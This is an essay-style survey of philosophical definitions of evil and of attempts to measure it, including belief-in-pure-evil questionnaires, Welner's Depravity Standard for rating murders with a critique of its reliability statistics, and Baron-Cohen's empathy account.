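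Calder (2022), in *Evil and Feminist Ethics*, argues that Card's theory cannot separate doing evil from being complicit in it, so it counts some acts that seem merely wrong as evils. He adds the requirement that a person who does evil must be close to the victim or to the harm, whether socially, physically or through their own agency. Under this requirement, a clerk whose only part in a mass deportation was ordering the office's stationery would be complicit at most.

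Culpability is the least disputed constituent of evil, but there is disagreement about which people are culpable. A rattlesnake that kills a child does no evil, because it is not culpable. Psychopaths are a harder case. They know which acts society forbids, but they don't seem to care. Some philosophers think that a person who is completely unmoved by a moral rule has not understood it, in which case psychopaths may not know that what they do is wrong. Susan Wolf imagines Jojo, who is raised by his father, a brutal dictator, to see nothing wrong with torture. Wolf argues that Jojo is not responsible for torturing people, because his upbringing left him unable to judge that it is wrong. Anyone who rates acts as evil has to take a position on such cases, which is one reason psychiatrists disagree about using the word in court.

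Culpability and terrible harm together may not be enough to make someone an evildoer. Formosa describes a driver who has just lost his job, drives carelessly and kills a pedestrian. The driver is to blame, and he could have foreseen that someone might die, so he appears to be an evildoer under Card's definition. People would call him an evildoer if he had run the pedestrian over for fun, but few would do so in this case.

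Formosa concludes that no single extra ingredient turns a wrong into an evil. His own theory has two fixed requirements, which are that the agent is morally responsible and that someone suffers what would normally be a very significant harm. Beyond these, the agent must have acted very badly, and people should judge this by weighing several factors:

- how much the agent knew, planned and thought about the act;
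- how reprehensible the motive was, with racism and sadism worse than anger;
- how far the harm went above the minimum, and whether it exceeded what the agent's own goal required.

Formosa says that none of these factors is necessary or sufficient, and that no rule can fix how much each one counts, so people must decide case by case. This part of his theory treats evil much like a cluster concept, and it handles the bomber, the official and the driver better than the simpler definitions do. It also means that two people could agree on every fact about a crime, and on every factor, and still disagree about whether it was evil. A researcher who turned the theory into a composite score would have to choose the weights, since Formosa declines to give any.

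### Evil people

Most philosophers define an evil person as someone who does evil acts or tends to do them. Russell prefers the tendency, because someone may brood for years over a massacre and then carry it out in a single day. According to Cole, in *Deliver us from Evil*, Russell requires the tendency to be strong, very hard to change, and present when the person is free to do as he likes. The last condition is meant to exclude people like the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's experiments, who gave a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Calder objects that everyone is under some situational pressure, perhaps all the time, so it is unclear whom the condition excludes.

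A definition based on acts also misses the cowardly sadist, who longs to see people suffer but never dares to hurt anyone. Calder therefore looks at what a person regularly wants. Daniel Haybron starts from the evil person instead of the evil act, and looks at motives and feelings together.

In *Consistency of character and the character of evil*, Haybron contrasts two ways to pick out evil people. He thinks most writers consider someone evil if they have some vice, such as cruelty, to an extreme degree. Haybron instead thinks evil people are consistently vicious. They have no good side, and goodness moves them little or not at all. A torturer who is a loyal and generous friend might be evil on the first view but not on Haybron's.

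The two views call for different measurements. To find an extreme vice, a researcher could measure cruelty alone, much as psychologists measure dark personality traits. To apply Haybron's test, she would need a full profile of someone's character, and a decent score on any important virtue would rule out calling that person evil. Averaging the scores would not work, because a very high score for cruelty could outweigh a decent score for loyalty.

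### A difference of degree or of kind

Russell thinks that an evil act is just a very wrong act. Many others think that evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing. Garrard and McNaughton call the first view assimilationism and the second distinctivism, which they defend. *A Conception of Evil* calls evil a "wrong-intensifier", which fits both views, since an act might become evil through more of what made it wrong or through something new.

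Philosophers disagree about what counts as a difference in kind. Under Steiner's strict test, every evil act must have some quality that ordinary wrongs completely lack. He thinks pleasure is such a quality. Calder thinks it is enough for two concepts to have different essential properties. He argues that an evildoer must intend serious harm, whereas people can do wrong by cheating or taking risks without intending to harm anyone. Some wrongs may also involve this intention, but it isn't essential to wrongdoing.

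Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington suggest a third kind of difference, which they illustrate with altruism and heroism. In both altruistic and heroic acts, the agent sacrifices or risks something to help others. An act is more altruistic the more the agent does it for other people's sake, and more heroic the more she sacrifices or risks. The two concepts have the same components, but their degrees depend on different ones. They suggest that Card could likewise say that more harm makes an act more evil without making it more wrong.

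The answer also depends on what makes acts wrong in the first place. Formosa builds a theory of evil from a simple form of utilitarianism, on which an act is wrong if it fails to produce as much happiness as possible. An evil act would then be one that comes close to producing as much unhappiness as possible, which is a difference of degree. He imagines an agent with three options:

| Option | Change in total happiness |
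|---|---|
| Eat some cake | +1 |
| Torture one innocent person | −1,000,000 |
| Take down a social media site, mildly annoying a billion people | −1,000,000,000 |

The torture does a thousandth of the outage's damage, so the theory implies that the outage is evil and the torture is not. Formosa thinks this is the wrong result, though a utilitarian could reject his intuition. Other theories of wrongdoing give different answers. A virtue-based theory, for example, treats evil as different in kind from other wrongdoing, because it holds that only a vicious person deliberately chooses to do serious harm.

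If Russell is right, a researcher could in principle score all wrongs from 0 to 100 and call everything above 90 evil. If Steiner is right, an act that gave the wrongdoer no pleasure could not be evil, however wrong it was. The researcher would first have to ask whether the wrongdoer took pleasure in the act, which is a yes-or-no question, and could use a scale only to rank the acts that met this condition. Liberto and Harrington's view would require separate scales for wrongness and evil, and the same crimes might rank differently on each.

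Even on Russell's view, someone has to choose the number 90. Matthew Kramer argues that a community has a duty to execute people guilty of "extravagant" evil. Carol Steiker, a legal scholar and former public defender, replied in a review that evil acts range from less to more extreme, with no clear boundary that could decide whether someone lives or dies. An unclear boundary would matter much less if it decided only which crimes historians call evil.

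The case of the careless driver seems to show that evil requires a bad motive as well as terrible harm. Russell can answer that careless killing is less wrong than murder and so falls lower on the same scale. The case therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it does count against any scale that measures only harm.

### Whether to keep the word

Some writers would stop using "evil" in the narrow sense. The historian Inga Clendinnen thought that calling something like a massacre evil dismisses it as impossible to understand, when the historian's job is to understand it.

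Phillip Cole came to a similar view after setting out to show that human beings can want others to suffer for its own sake, which Hobbes, Hume and Kant had denied. After studying child murderers, torturers and the perpetrators of the Holocaust, he could no longer make sense of the idea. Cole now thinks that an evil person is a character in a story, whose motives are whatever the plot requires. When two ten-year-old boys in England tortured and killed a toddler, James Bulger, people wanted to know why these boys had done it when others with similar backgrounds do nothing of the kind. Cole thinks that people use "evil" in place of an explanation, but that the word doesn't provide one.

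Garrard answers that calling an act evil can explain at least part of what happened. Her evildoer is someone for whom a decisive reason has no force, like a man who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to keep his clothes clean and feels no pull towards saving the child. Calling his act evil means saying that he was blind to that reason, which helps explain what he did. Cole replies that the blindness alone explains the act and that the word "evil" adds nothing.

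Cole seems to be right about this, but that isn't a good reason to drop the word. Socio-economic status doesn't explain anyone's income either, and researchers still find it a useful summary. "Evil" could summarise facts about harm, motive and blame in the same way.

Defenders of the word "evil" mostly want it to condemn things. Haybron says that calling Hitler or the Holocaust "very wrong" is inadequate, however many times one repeats "very". Garrard and McNaughton argue that the concept picks out the acts that people rightly respond to with moral horror. Card adds the practical argument that if evils are the worst wrongs, people with limited time and money should deal with them first. She thought preventing domestic violence was more urgent than securing equal pay.

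Cole doubts that we need the concept of evil to make sense of horrific acts. He points to a report from the Congo by the journalist Adam Hochschild, who described atrocities without calling anyone evil. Hochschild attributed them to greed, fear, demagogic leaders and the example of other soldiers. An entry in the Encyclopedia of Violence, Peace, and Conflict credits science with reducing the wholesale use of "evil" and making people distinguish between specific ills.

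Cole also objects that the word "evil" is dangerous. He says that politicians and the popular press portray evil people as monsters in human shape, and nobody negotiates with monsters or tries to reform them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites George W. Bush, who called terrorists "evildoers" and named Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil", and says this probably made the mistreatment of suspected terrorists more likely. Card replied that people abuse every moral word, including "right" and "wrong". But Russell accepts that evil people are, for practical purposes, beyond redemption, and Cole thinks this is very close to believing in monsters.

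Whether people who believe in monsters treat others more harshly is a question that psychologists can study.

### Measuring belief in pure evil and pure good

Webster and Saucier (2013), in *Angels and Demons Are Among Us*, built two questionnaires that measure how strongly people believe in pure evil and pure good. Someone with a high score on the first believes that purely evil people exist, but neither questionnaire measures how evil or good a person is. The researchers took no position on whether pure evil exists.

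They took their account of pure evil from the social psychologist Roy Baumeister, who described eight beliefs that he thought belonged together. They wrote their own list for pure good, partly by reversing Baumeister's and partly by drawing on research on altruism. Some of Baumeister's beliefs have no obvious opposite, so the rows below are not opposing pairs.

| Pure evil | Pure good |
|---|---|
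| Evildoers harm people intentionally | Purely good people help intentionally |
| They enjoy it | They expect no reward |
| Their victims are innocent | They help anyone in need, even enemies |
| They destroy peace and order | They avoid hurting anyone in the process |
| They are outsiders | Evil cannot corrupt them |
| They will never change | Their goodness is a stable trait |
| They are egotists | They make society more peaceful |
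| They cannot control their anger | They are rare |

Compared with the philosophers' constituents, Baumeister's list is much more about the kind of person who does evil and much less about how badly the victim suffers.

Webster and Saucier wrote 65 statements about evil and 53 about good, such as "Some people are just pure evil", and asked students to rate each one from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 7 (agree very strongly). They kept the 22 statements about evil and 28 about good whose ratings correlated at least .30 with the total in both of their first two studies. This removed the statements written for the innocent victim and the outsider, so the final questionnaire covers only six of Baumeister's eight beliefs. It also removed the idea that goodness is a stable trait.

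All five studies used psychology students at one university in the American Midwest. The first two, with 255 and 297 students, tested the statements along with attitudes to punishment. For the third, 57 students from the second study answered again after about two months. In the fourth, 132 students answered questions about foreign policy, and in the fifth, 101 answered questions about religion and domestic policy.

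People who agreed with one statement about pure evil tended to agree with the rest, and the same was true for pure good. Alpha, a statistic that is close to 1 when answers are consistent in this way, was between .88 and .95 for pure evil and between .91 and .93 for pure good. Students' scores taken two months apart correlated .63 for evil and .78 for good. Webster and Saucier concluded that each belief is a single construct, as Baumeister had predicted for evil.

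Alpha is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it rises with the number of statements. If *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between any two of them, then for standardised ratings

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 22 statements, an average correlation of only .25 gives an alpha of .88. Two separate beliefs could produce almost the same figure. Suppose 11 of the statements were about cruelty and 11 about whether people can change, and that statements correlated .5 with others on the same topic and zero with those on the other topic. The average correlation would be about .24 and alpha would be .87. Every statement would also pass the .30 test. Factor analysis, which looks for separate groups of statements, could have tested this directly, but Webster and Saucier decided against it, saying that alpha was a simpler test of Baumeister's theory.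 Their results show that the answers can reasonably be added up, but not whether they reflect a single belief.

Belief in pure evil and belief in pure good turned out to be almost unrelated, with correlations close to zero in every study. They also had different links with other attitudes:

| Attitude | Belief in pure evil | Belief in pure good |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the death penalty (studies 1 and 2) | .32, .31 | −.21, −.14 |
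| Support for rehabilitating criminals (studies 1 and 2) | −.27, −.21 | .38, .32 |
| Longer sentences for assault (studies 1 and 2) | .29, .28 | −.02, .07 |
| Support for pre-emptive military force (study 4) | .42 | −.10 |
| Support for torture (study 4) | .25 | −.25 |
| Support for diplomacy (study 4) | −.05 | .40 |
| Support for social programmes (study 5) | −.30 | .09 |

Students who believed more strongly in pure evil were harsher on criminals and more willing to use force abroad, though no less willing to try diplomacy. Students who believed in pure good were gentler, but they were more likely than others to support military action against Iran if Iran provoked it. More devout Christians tended to believe more in pure good (.44), but they believed in pure evil about as much as anyone else.

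These links are modest. A correlation of .32 means that belief in pure evil accounts for about 10 percent of the differences in support for the death penalty. Some of the links also arise partly because the questionnaire itself includes opinions about punishment and reform. One of its statements is "There is no point in trying to reform evil people", and another is that evildoers should be locked up for good. Someone who agrees with these will tend to oppose rehabilitation. The results for torture and social programmes are harder to explain this way.

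The typical student in these studies neither accepted nor rejected the idea of pure evil. The average score for belief in it was between 3.6 and 4.1, close to the midpoint of the scale, so the studies don't show that most people hold the monstrous view that worries Cole. Average scores for belief in pure good were higher, at about 5.

Webster and Saucier assume that these beliefs make people more or less aggressive, but they acknowledge that their studies can't establish this. A person who already wants harsh punishments may find it convenient to think of criminals as evil. Two earlier experiments that they cite provide better evidence. In these, people reacted more aggressively to an offender whom the researchers had linked with evil symbols or given "evil" mannerisms. The results support Cole's warning about monsters, but they are less relevant to a definition such as Card's, which an ordinary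 negligent person could meet.

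## Scoring the worst crimes: the Depravity Standard

American juries have to make the kind of judgment that philosophers of evil argue about. In many states, a murderer can receive a harsher sentence, sometimes death, if the murder was "heinous, atrocious or cruel". Lawyers call a fact that allows a harsher sentence an aggravating factor. Most of these are fairly easy to check, such as whether the victim was a police officer. But whether a murder was heinous is a moral question, and most jurors who answer it have never sentenced anyone before.

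Michael Welner, a forensic psychiatrist, has worked on this problem since the early 2000s. His team's Depravity Standard splits depravity into 25 items, weights each one, and turns the total into a percentile that compares one murder with others.

### Why courts wanted a definition

Welner, O'Malley and colleagues, in *The Depravity Standard I* (2018), collected the wording of these laws from across the country. Some legislatures define their terms and others don't, as these examples show:

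| State | What makes a murder bad enough |
|---|---|
| Florida | It was "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel", with no further definition |
| Tennessee | It involved torture, or serious physical abuse beyond what it took to kill |
| Arkansas (for "depraved") | The killer relished the murder, or was indifferent to the victim's suffering and took pleasure in killing |
| Kansas | It was heinous, atrocious or cruel, even if the victim felt no pain and did not know what was coming |
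| South Dakota | It involved torture, depravity of mind or aggravated battery, or the victim was under 13 |

Arkansas comes close to Steiner's view that evil requires pleasure, while Tennessee's lawmakers looked only at what the killer did to the victim.

The Supreme Court has dealt with such wording several times. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), it ruled by five votes to four that states were imposing the death penalty arbitrarily, which made it a cruel and unusual punishment. States responded by listing aggravating factors. In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the defence argued that Georgia's clause about vile and inhuman murders could cover any murder. The Court upheld the clause, partly because Georgia's courts could compare each death sentence with those in similar cases. The justices also noted that jurors have little experience of sentencing, and said it would help to tell them which factors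 the state, "representing organized society", considers relevant.

Four years later, in *Godfrey v. Georgia*, the Court rejected a death sentence under the same clause for a man who had killed his wife and mother-in-law with a shotgun. The Georgia courts had read the clause so broadly that an ordinary person could apply it to almost every murder. In *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), the Court upheld the death sentence of a man who had shot an off-duty marine and left him in the desert, where the marine died of dehydration, starvation and pneumonia. Welner and colleagues read *Walton* as requiring clear and objective standards.

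State courts still reached results that are hard to reconcile. In 1992 the Florida Supreme Court found a murder heinous because the victim, a shop clerk, must have been terrified when the killer forced her to drive to a remote place and walk through a dark field at knifepoint. In a 1999 case, a man had held a couple at gunpoint, sent the husband into a bank for $50,000, and shot them both in a deserted area. The court refused to call these murders heinous, reasoning that any account of what the victims had felt was speculation.

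Welner's team took *Gregg* as a reason to ask the public what makes a crime depraved. The justices had spoken of guidance from the state, which a legislature could also provide. Welner and colleagues distrust legislative guidance because lawmakers negotiate the wording of statutes and face pressure from lobbyists.

### Building the list

Michael Stone, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, had already ranked killers on a 22-grade scale of evil, from people who kill with justification up to psychopathic torture-murderers. He based the order on his own experience, and the grades combine the killers' actions and their psychiatric diagnoses. Welner wanted a list that described the crime and left out the diagnosis.

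In *The Depravity Standard II* (2018), Welner, O'Malley and colleagues report that they began with 165 appeals from 1982 to 2002 in which a court had upheld a finding that a crime was heinous, or something similar, and had explained why. They set aside six irrelevant cases and drew 110 of the rest at random. Welner sorted the judges' reasons into 15 themes, such as prolonging the victim's suffering, and three other raters coded the same cases. Because the sample included only crimes that courts had called heinous or something similar, the themes show what judges point to when they use such words, but not that more ordinary murders lack those features.

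To catch anything the judges had missed, the team asked people to read about a fictional killing and suggest depraved intentions, actions and attitudes. The 91 who gave usable answers included students, psychologists, judges and nurses. Their suggestions added 11 themes, for a total of 26 candidate items. One of the new themes was the wish to terrorise people other than the victim. Welner and colleagues think it came up because people were answering after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

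Next, 25,096 people in the United States took an online survey, rating each item as not depraved, somewhat depraved or especially depraved. The team counted either of the last two answers as support. Every item passed, with support lowest for overreacting to a trivial irritant (69.5 percent) and highest for prolonging the victim's suffering (99.1 percent). Items could not easily fail, because respondents only had to agree that something nasty about a crime was at least somewhat depraved.

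The respondents had chosen to take part, often after seeing Welner in the news, and about four in five were White. Average ratings were similar in the 12 states with the most respondents, and the team inferred from this that Americans share a standard that transcends individual differences. But state averages can be similar even when people within each state disagree.

The team then applied the items to real murders. It asked more than 150 jurisdictions for closed case files. Nine sent a total of 797, and 770 were complete enough to use. Interns at The Forensic Panel, the consulting firm that Welner founded, read the files and recorded whether each item was present, absent or impossible to judge. When two interns disagreed or a case didn't fit the definitions, the team revised them, and they grew into a manual with examples of what counts and what doesn't. The team dropped one item, that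 the killer could have committed the crime in a less depraved way, because it overlapped with several others.

The remaining 25 items fall into four groups:

| Group | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 9 | Wanting to disfigure the victim; killing for excitement; killing to show off |
| Victim choice | 3 | Choosing a helpless victim; exploiting a close and trusting relationship; choosing a victim out of prejudice |
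| Actions | 8 | Prolonging the victim's physical suffering; doing an exceptional amount of physical harm |
| Attitudes | 5 | Taking pleasure in the crime; being indifferent to it; blaming the victim |

The Depravity Standard includes most of the components that philosophers proposed for evil. It lists both the pleasure in Steiner's theory and the indifference that was a problem for that theory, but neither is necessary. A murder can be depraved in many ways, so depravity is a cluster concept. The standard leaves out culpability because it is for people whom a court has already convicted.

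The Depravity Standard counts intentions even if they fail, so the foiled bomber would no longer score zero. Welner and colleagues compare two men who would score the same if only deaths counted, since each shot one person dead after being refused entry to a building. One had quarrelled with a bouncer, while the other had come to a New York television studio with a loaded AK-47, planning a mass shooting.

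Two of the items, "influencing depravity in others" and an intent of "progressively increasing depravity", still contain the word that the list is supposed to explain. Survey respondents had to rely on their own idea of depravity to rate these items, although the manual later gave raters detailed criteria.

### Do raters agree?

In *The Depravity Standard III* (2018), Welner, O'Malley and colleagues tested reliability on 250 of the murder files, which two independent groups of trained raters had scored. They treated "impossible to judge" as "absent" because a prosecutor has to prove that an aggravating factor is present.

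Raters who said "absent" every time would agree with one another perfectly, so researchers usually correct for agreement that could arise by chance. Two common statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, use the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

AC1 and kappa estimate chance agreement differently, and their results for this tool differ greatly. Item 4, killing for the excitement of the act, has a nearly perfect AC1 of 0.992 but a kappa of 0.000, which means that the raters agreed no more than chance would predict.

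An invented table shows how both can be true. Suppose that one rater finds item 4 in two of the 250 cases and the other never finds it:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater A: no | 0 | 248 | 248 |
| Total | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The raters agree on 248 of 250 cases, so observed agreement is 0.992. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater says yes or no. Rater B always says no and Rater A says no 99.2 percent of the time, so chance agreement is also 0.992. The top of the formula is then 0.992 − 0.992, so kappa is zero.

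AC1 uses the average share of yes answers, *q*, and sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*). Here *q* is 1/250, or 0.004, so chance agreement is only about 0.008, and

AC1 = (0.992 − 0.008) / (1 − 0.008) = 0.992.

The invented counts reproduce both published figures. If the real counts were like these, the two groups never agreed that a murderer had killed for excitement. The figures for item 3, the intent to disfigure, are 0.988 and 0.394, which fit a table in which both groups said yes in only one case and disagreed about three others.

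Welner and colleagues preferred AC1 because kappa can be low, or even negative, when almost every answer is the same. Kappa does have this flaw, but AC1 is still not the right guide here, because only a yes adds to a murderer's score, and a court is likely to argue about an item only when a prosecutor says it is present. Nearly all the agreement behind an AC1 figure like 0.992 comes from murders in which nobody would have asked whether the item was present. Only one of the 25 items has a kappa of at least 0.61, the threshold for substantial agreement on a widely used scale, and 13 are below 0.41.

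Item 20, overreacting to a trivial irritant, had low agreement even on AC1 (0.363). The team discussed the disagreements, rewrote the definition and trained ten new raters, whose AC1 was 0.818 and kappa 0.566. That is a real improvement, but the new raters scored the same 250 files that had prompted the changes, and those files came from the set on which the team had developed all its other definitions. A fairer test would use new files and raters more like jurors. The interns who did the rating had two hours of training, then up to ten practice cases with individual feedback, and the firm had accepted only about 3 percent of applicants.

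### Weighing the items

To set the weights, 1,273 adults in the United States, again online volunteers, rated how depraved each item makes a murder, from 1 to 100. Almost 88 percent were White, so the team gave extra weight to the answers of under-represented groups, but this made little difference to the averages. Prolonging the victim's physical suffering scored highest, at 87.65, and overreacting to a trivial irritant scored lowest, at 55.04.

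These ratings had an alpha of 0.959, which Welner and colleagues offer as evidence that the items belong together. Alpha was also high for belief in pure evil, but it is even less informative here because it describes the people who answered the survey. Those who rated showing off as very depraved tended to rate disfigurement the same way. Some of them may simply have used the top of the scale more than others did.

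The alpha doesn't measure whether murderers who show off also tend to disfigure their victims. To find that out, the team would have to check which items occur together in the murder files, but it published only how often each one occurs. The items may not need to occur together. A killer who chose his victim out of prejudice and one who tortured a relative for hours may have nothing in common except that both crimes were terrible. That would fit a formative model, which doesn't need a high alpha.

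### Adding up a murder

In the intended court procedure, lawyers argue over whether each item is present, and the judge or jury decides. Someone then adds up the weights of the items found present and looks up the total in a table of percentiles, which the team calculated from 582 of the murder files. About a quarter of those murders had no items and scored zero. The median score was 125.76, and no case had more than 14 items.

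In one imaginary murder, the killer chose a helpless victim and prolonged her suffering. In another, the killer overreacted to a trivial irritant, wanted to show off, drew someone else into crime to avoid punishment, and indulged in acts that didn't fit the situation.

| Items present | Score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged suffering (87.65), helpless victim (80.53) | 168.18 | between the 65th and 70th |
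| Showing off (56.98), drawing others into crime (60.23), indulgence (63.14), overreaction (55.04) | 235.39 | between the 75th and 80th |

The second murder scores higher because it has more items, although the public rated the first murder's items as more depraved and many people would surely think it was worse. Because the weights run only from 55 to 88, the number of items matters far more than which ones they are. Any two items outscore any single item, and any three outscore any two, except that the two heaviest beat the three lightest by 0.06 points. A jury that just counted items would put most murders in nearly the same order.

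Welner and colleagues give an example that favours their method. Adding a third severe item, the victim's extreme terror, to prolonged suffering and helplessness brings the total to 252.84, which is higher than the score for the four lesser items. The weights do make a difference in a comparison like this, between three items and four.

The ranking of the two imaginary murders also depends on where the scale starts. Survey respondents rated how depraved each feature was, not how much it should add to a total. If a rating of 50 stood for the depravity of an ordinary murder and only the excess counted, the murder of the helpless victim would score 68.18 and the other 35.39. The order changes once the starting point is above about 33.6, and nothing in the survey indicates where it should be. Adding the scores assumes that features of a murder can be added together, which some philosophers doubt.

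A single disputed item can change a murder's score substantially. If a jury finds only that the victim suffered with unusual terror, the score is 84.66, at the 45th percentile. If it also finds an exceptional degree of physical harm, the score rises to 163.47, above the 60th percentile. The kappa for exceptional harm is 0.389, so two careful juries could easily disagree about that item.

Welner and colleagues describe the 75th percentile as worse than 75 percent of murders in the United States. But the 582 files came from the few places that agreed to take part, and they include only murders that ended in a conviction. The percentiles might be different for murders elsewhere.

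The team also imagines a parole board choosing between two prisoners who are equally likely to reoffend. One has served 15 years for a murder at the 75th percentile, and the other has served 10 years for one at the 40th. The lower percentile would be a reason to release the second prisoner first. In the published table, the two percentiles correspond roughly to three items and one item.

### Should psychiatrists help to define evil?

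Psychiatrists argued about the project long before the scoring was ready. In a December 2003 editorial in the Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, R. I. Simon asked whether forensic psychiatrists should testify about evil, and warned that doing so involves a subjective moral judgment. Welner replied in the same issue that the law already depends on such judgments, so somebody has to define and standardise them.

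James Knoll made the most detailed attack in *The Recurrence of an Illusion* (2008), where he argued that evil doesn't exist in nature and that science therefore can't define it. He described the scale as a poll of current moral attitudes, and thought statistics about moral judgments are only facts about what people judge. He asked readers to imagine a pathologist who reports that a tissue sample shows inflammation and "a hint of evil". He thought psychiatrists who testified about evil would sound almost as absurd.

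Knoll also worried about what happens after the verdict. He cited a study of nurses at a high-security psychiatric hospital in Britain. When the nurses judged a patient to be evil, they stopped describing the patient in medical terms and saw them as beyond help, and this showed in the care plans. Knoll expected that prisoners officially found to be evil would face harassment from inmates and staff. He compared the project with the witch trials of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when official recognition of a new kind of wrongdoer led people to find more and more of them, mostly among those least able to defend themselves.

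Other psychiatrists objected to the scale's possible role in death penalty cases. They argued that jurors might sentence someone to death in the mistaken belief that science had guided the decision. They also thought mental health professionals should never argue for an execution.

Welner (2009), in *The Justice and Therapeutic Promise of Science-Based Research on Criminal Evil*, answered that evil exists because it exists in the law. Courts will go on calling crimes heinous whatever psychiatrists do, and prosecutors can now win the argument with theatrical appeals to emotion. Under his system, a prosecutor would have to prove something specific, such as the killer's intent to do as much damage as possible. Welner compared the project with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, which replaced psychiatrists' private ideas of illness with agreed criteria. He also insisted that the scale is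 for judging events, not people, and said there was no evidence that calling a crime depraved puts a prisoner in danger.

Knoll is right about what the survey measures. The appearance of "heinous" in a statute shows only that lawmakers use the word, which doesn't answer his claim about nature. But Welner doesn't need evil to exist in nature. If a jury has to decide what society considers the worst kind of murder, a poll of moral attitudes is relevant evidence, provided the sample is good. A psychologist's report of the results would be much easier to defend if it presented them as public opinion rather than as a finding about evil.

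The comparison with the psychiatric manual is weaker than it looks. Agreement on a diagnosis is useful partly because doctors can then check whether patients with that diagnosis recover on a particular drug. A depravity score can't be tested in a comparable way, because no later event would show whether a murder really was at the 75th percentile.

Welner's team has met the objection to psychiatrists testifying that a crime was evil by changing who does the scoring. In the 2018 papers, judges and jurors decide which items are present, often without an expert witness. Jurors would still see a percentile, which could seem more scientific than it is. The papers' main argument for the tool is that it would reduce bias, but they don't test whether jurors who use it are less biased than jurors who don't.

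### The Miller case

In *The Depravity Standard for Violent Crimes*, Welner, O'Malley and colleagues (2023) later adapted the tool to other crimes, such as assault and robbery, using 393 case files and the ratings of 1,590 people. They point out that in Illinois a sentence for "heinous battery" can range from 6 to 45 years, and that the statute has no guidance on who deserves a shorter or longer one. They also suggest that low scores could support leniency or early release.

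The most detailed published example of the tool's use concerns the two boys in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). In that case, the Supreme Court banned automatic sentences of life without parole for murderers under 18. Judges could still impose the sentence, but they had to consider each offender individually. A later ruling applied the ban to past cases, and about 2,000 prisoners asked for new sentences. In *The Depravity Standard and individualized assessment*, Welner and DeLisi (2022) proposed that the tool could help judges assess these offenders, and tried it on the *Miller* case.

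In 2003 Evan Miller, 14, and Colby Smith, 16, robbed a drunken neighbour, Cole Cannon, in his trailer. Cannon woke up and grabbed Miller by the throat, and Smith hit Cannon once with a baseball bat. Miller then beat Cannon repeatedly with his fists and the bat while Cannon begged him to stop. Before the last blow, Miller said, "I am God, I've come to take your life." The boys set fires to hide what they had done. Smith put a towel under Cannon's head to stop the bleeding and left a tap running to try to put the fires out.

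Welner and DeLisi gave Smith a score of zero. They gave Miller about 189, between the 65th and 70th percentiles, for killing for excitement, showing off and gratuitous indulgence. If the autopsy showed exceptional physical harm, his score would be 268, close to the 80th percentile. The scores separate two boys who took part in the same crime. They also match the view of the judge, who called Miller the main aggressor and in 2021 again sentenced him to life without parole. But Welner and DeLisi already knew the sentence when they scored the boys.

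Miller's total is also uncertain. Welner and DeLisi admit they may need more information to decide whether excitement fits better than showing off or whether both apply, yet they count both. If they counted only excitement, his score would fall to about 132, just above the median. Excitement is item 4, for which kappa was zero.

The case also shows how much the manual's definitions can differ from the phrases that the public rated. Under the manual, a killer who ignores a victim's plea about what her death would do to her family meets the item "disregarding the known consequences to the victim", but one who ignores only "don't kill me" doesn't, because no victim wants to die. This rule keeps the item from applying to a great many murders. But survey respondents had to open a menu to see a longer description, and someone who read only the short phrase could hardly have guessed the distinction.

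In 2009 Welner said that nothing in the research predicts whether a person can be redeemed. Welner and DeLisi now suggest that knowing which items are present can help a court judge whether they reflect immaturity or are "portents of career criminality". That is a prediction about a person, but no study of the tool followed offenders to see whether those with high scores went on to commit more crimes.

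### Use so far

Welner wrote in 2009 that prosecutors and defence lawyers had already asked to use the scale and that he had refused until the data were complete. In 2018 his team said the next phase would include releasing the murder guide and scoring pack to the justice system. Those two papers and the one on Miller don't report any court using a score to sentence or release anyone. *What we're doing*, on the project's website, describes the tool as a guideline that leaves the decision to the judge and jury.

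The people who built the Depravity Standard also ran these tests of it. Most of the 2018 papers' authors worked at Welner's firm, its interns rated the murder files, and its review board approved the survey that set the weights. According to Pacific Standard's *Evil Genius*, Welner has put tens of thousands of dollars of his own money into the project, and the papers don't show that he has made any from it. He and DeLisi declared no conflicts of interest, but Welner has a professional stake in the tool's success. An outside team could check the most important results by giving the manual and some new files to ordinary jurors.

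A score like this is less risky when it is used to compare many cases. Welner and colleagues describe a study in which a researcher named Donohue examined 205 Connecticut murders, from 1973 to 2007, that were eligible for the death penalty. Lawyers wrote short summaries that left out the outcome and the race of everyone involved. Students at two law schools then rated each murder from 1 to 3 on the victim's suffering, the victim's characteristics, the killer's intent and the number of victims. Donohue concluded that Connecticut had not kept the death penalty for the worst murders. Nobody's sentence depended on any one rating, and random errors matter less in a comparison of 205 cases than in a decision about one prisoner.

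Welner's files could support a study of the same kind. The team kept 148 murders from Little Rock, Arkansas, out of its percentiles because too many of them (102) were capital cases. The 148 murders averaged 3.2 items each, compared with 2.2 in the other places, so the tool captures some of what prosecutors and juries treat as worse. Part of the gap could arise because files on capital cases may be more thorough, and the tool counts missing evidence as a no. Of the 148 murders, 26 had no items. Some of those may have been capital cases for a reason the Depravity Standard doesn't count, such as the killing of a police officer.

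## Malevolent people: lack of empathy, dark traits and their common core

Welner insisted that his scale rates crimes, not the people who commit them. Many psychologists instead study malevolent people, including those who have never broken a law. The simplest proposal is to stop talking about evil and measure only a lack of empathy.

### Replacing "evil" with lost empathy

In *The Science of Evil* (2011), the Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen argued that the term "empathy erosion" has scientific value in explaining cruelty, while "evil" has none. On his account, when people are cruel, a brain circuit that supports empathy is not working properly. The failure may be brief, for example under stress, or lasting, because of childhood neglect or genes. He describes empathy as following a bell curve from zero to six degrees, with most people in the middle.

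He told Waldman (2016), in *Exchange with Simon Baron-Cohen*, that "evil" expresses people's horror at an act without explaining it, whereas researchers can study empathy in behaviour, genes and brain scans. He divides it into two parts:

- Cognitive empathy is the ability to imagine what someone else is thinking and feeling.
- Affective empathy is the drive to respond to those thoughts and feelings with an appropriate emotion.

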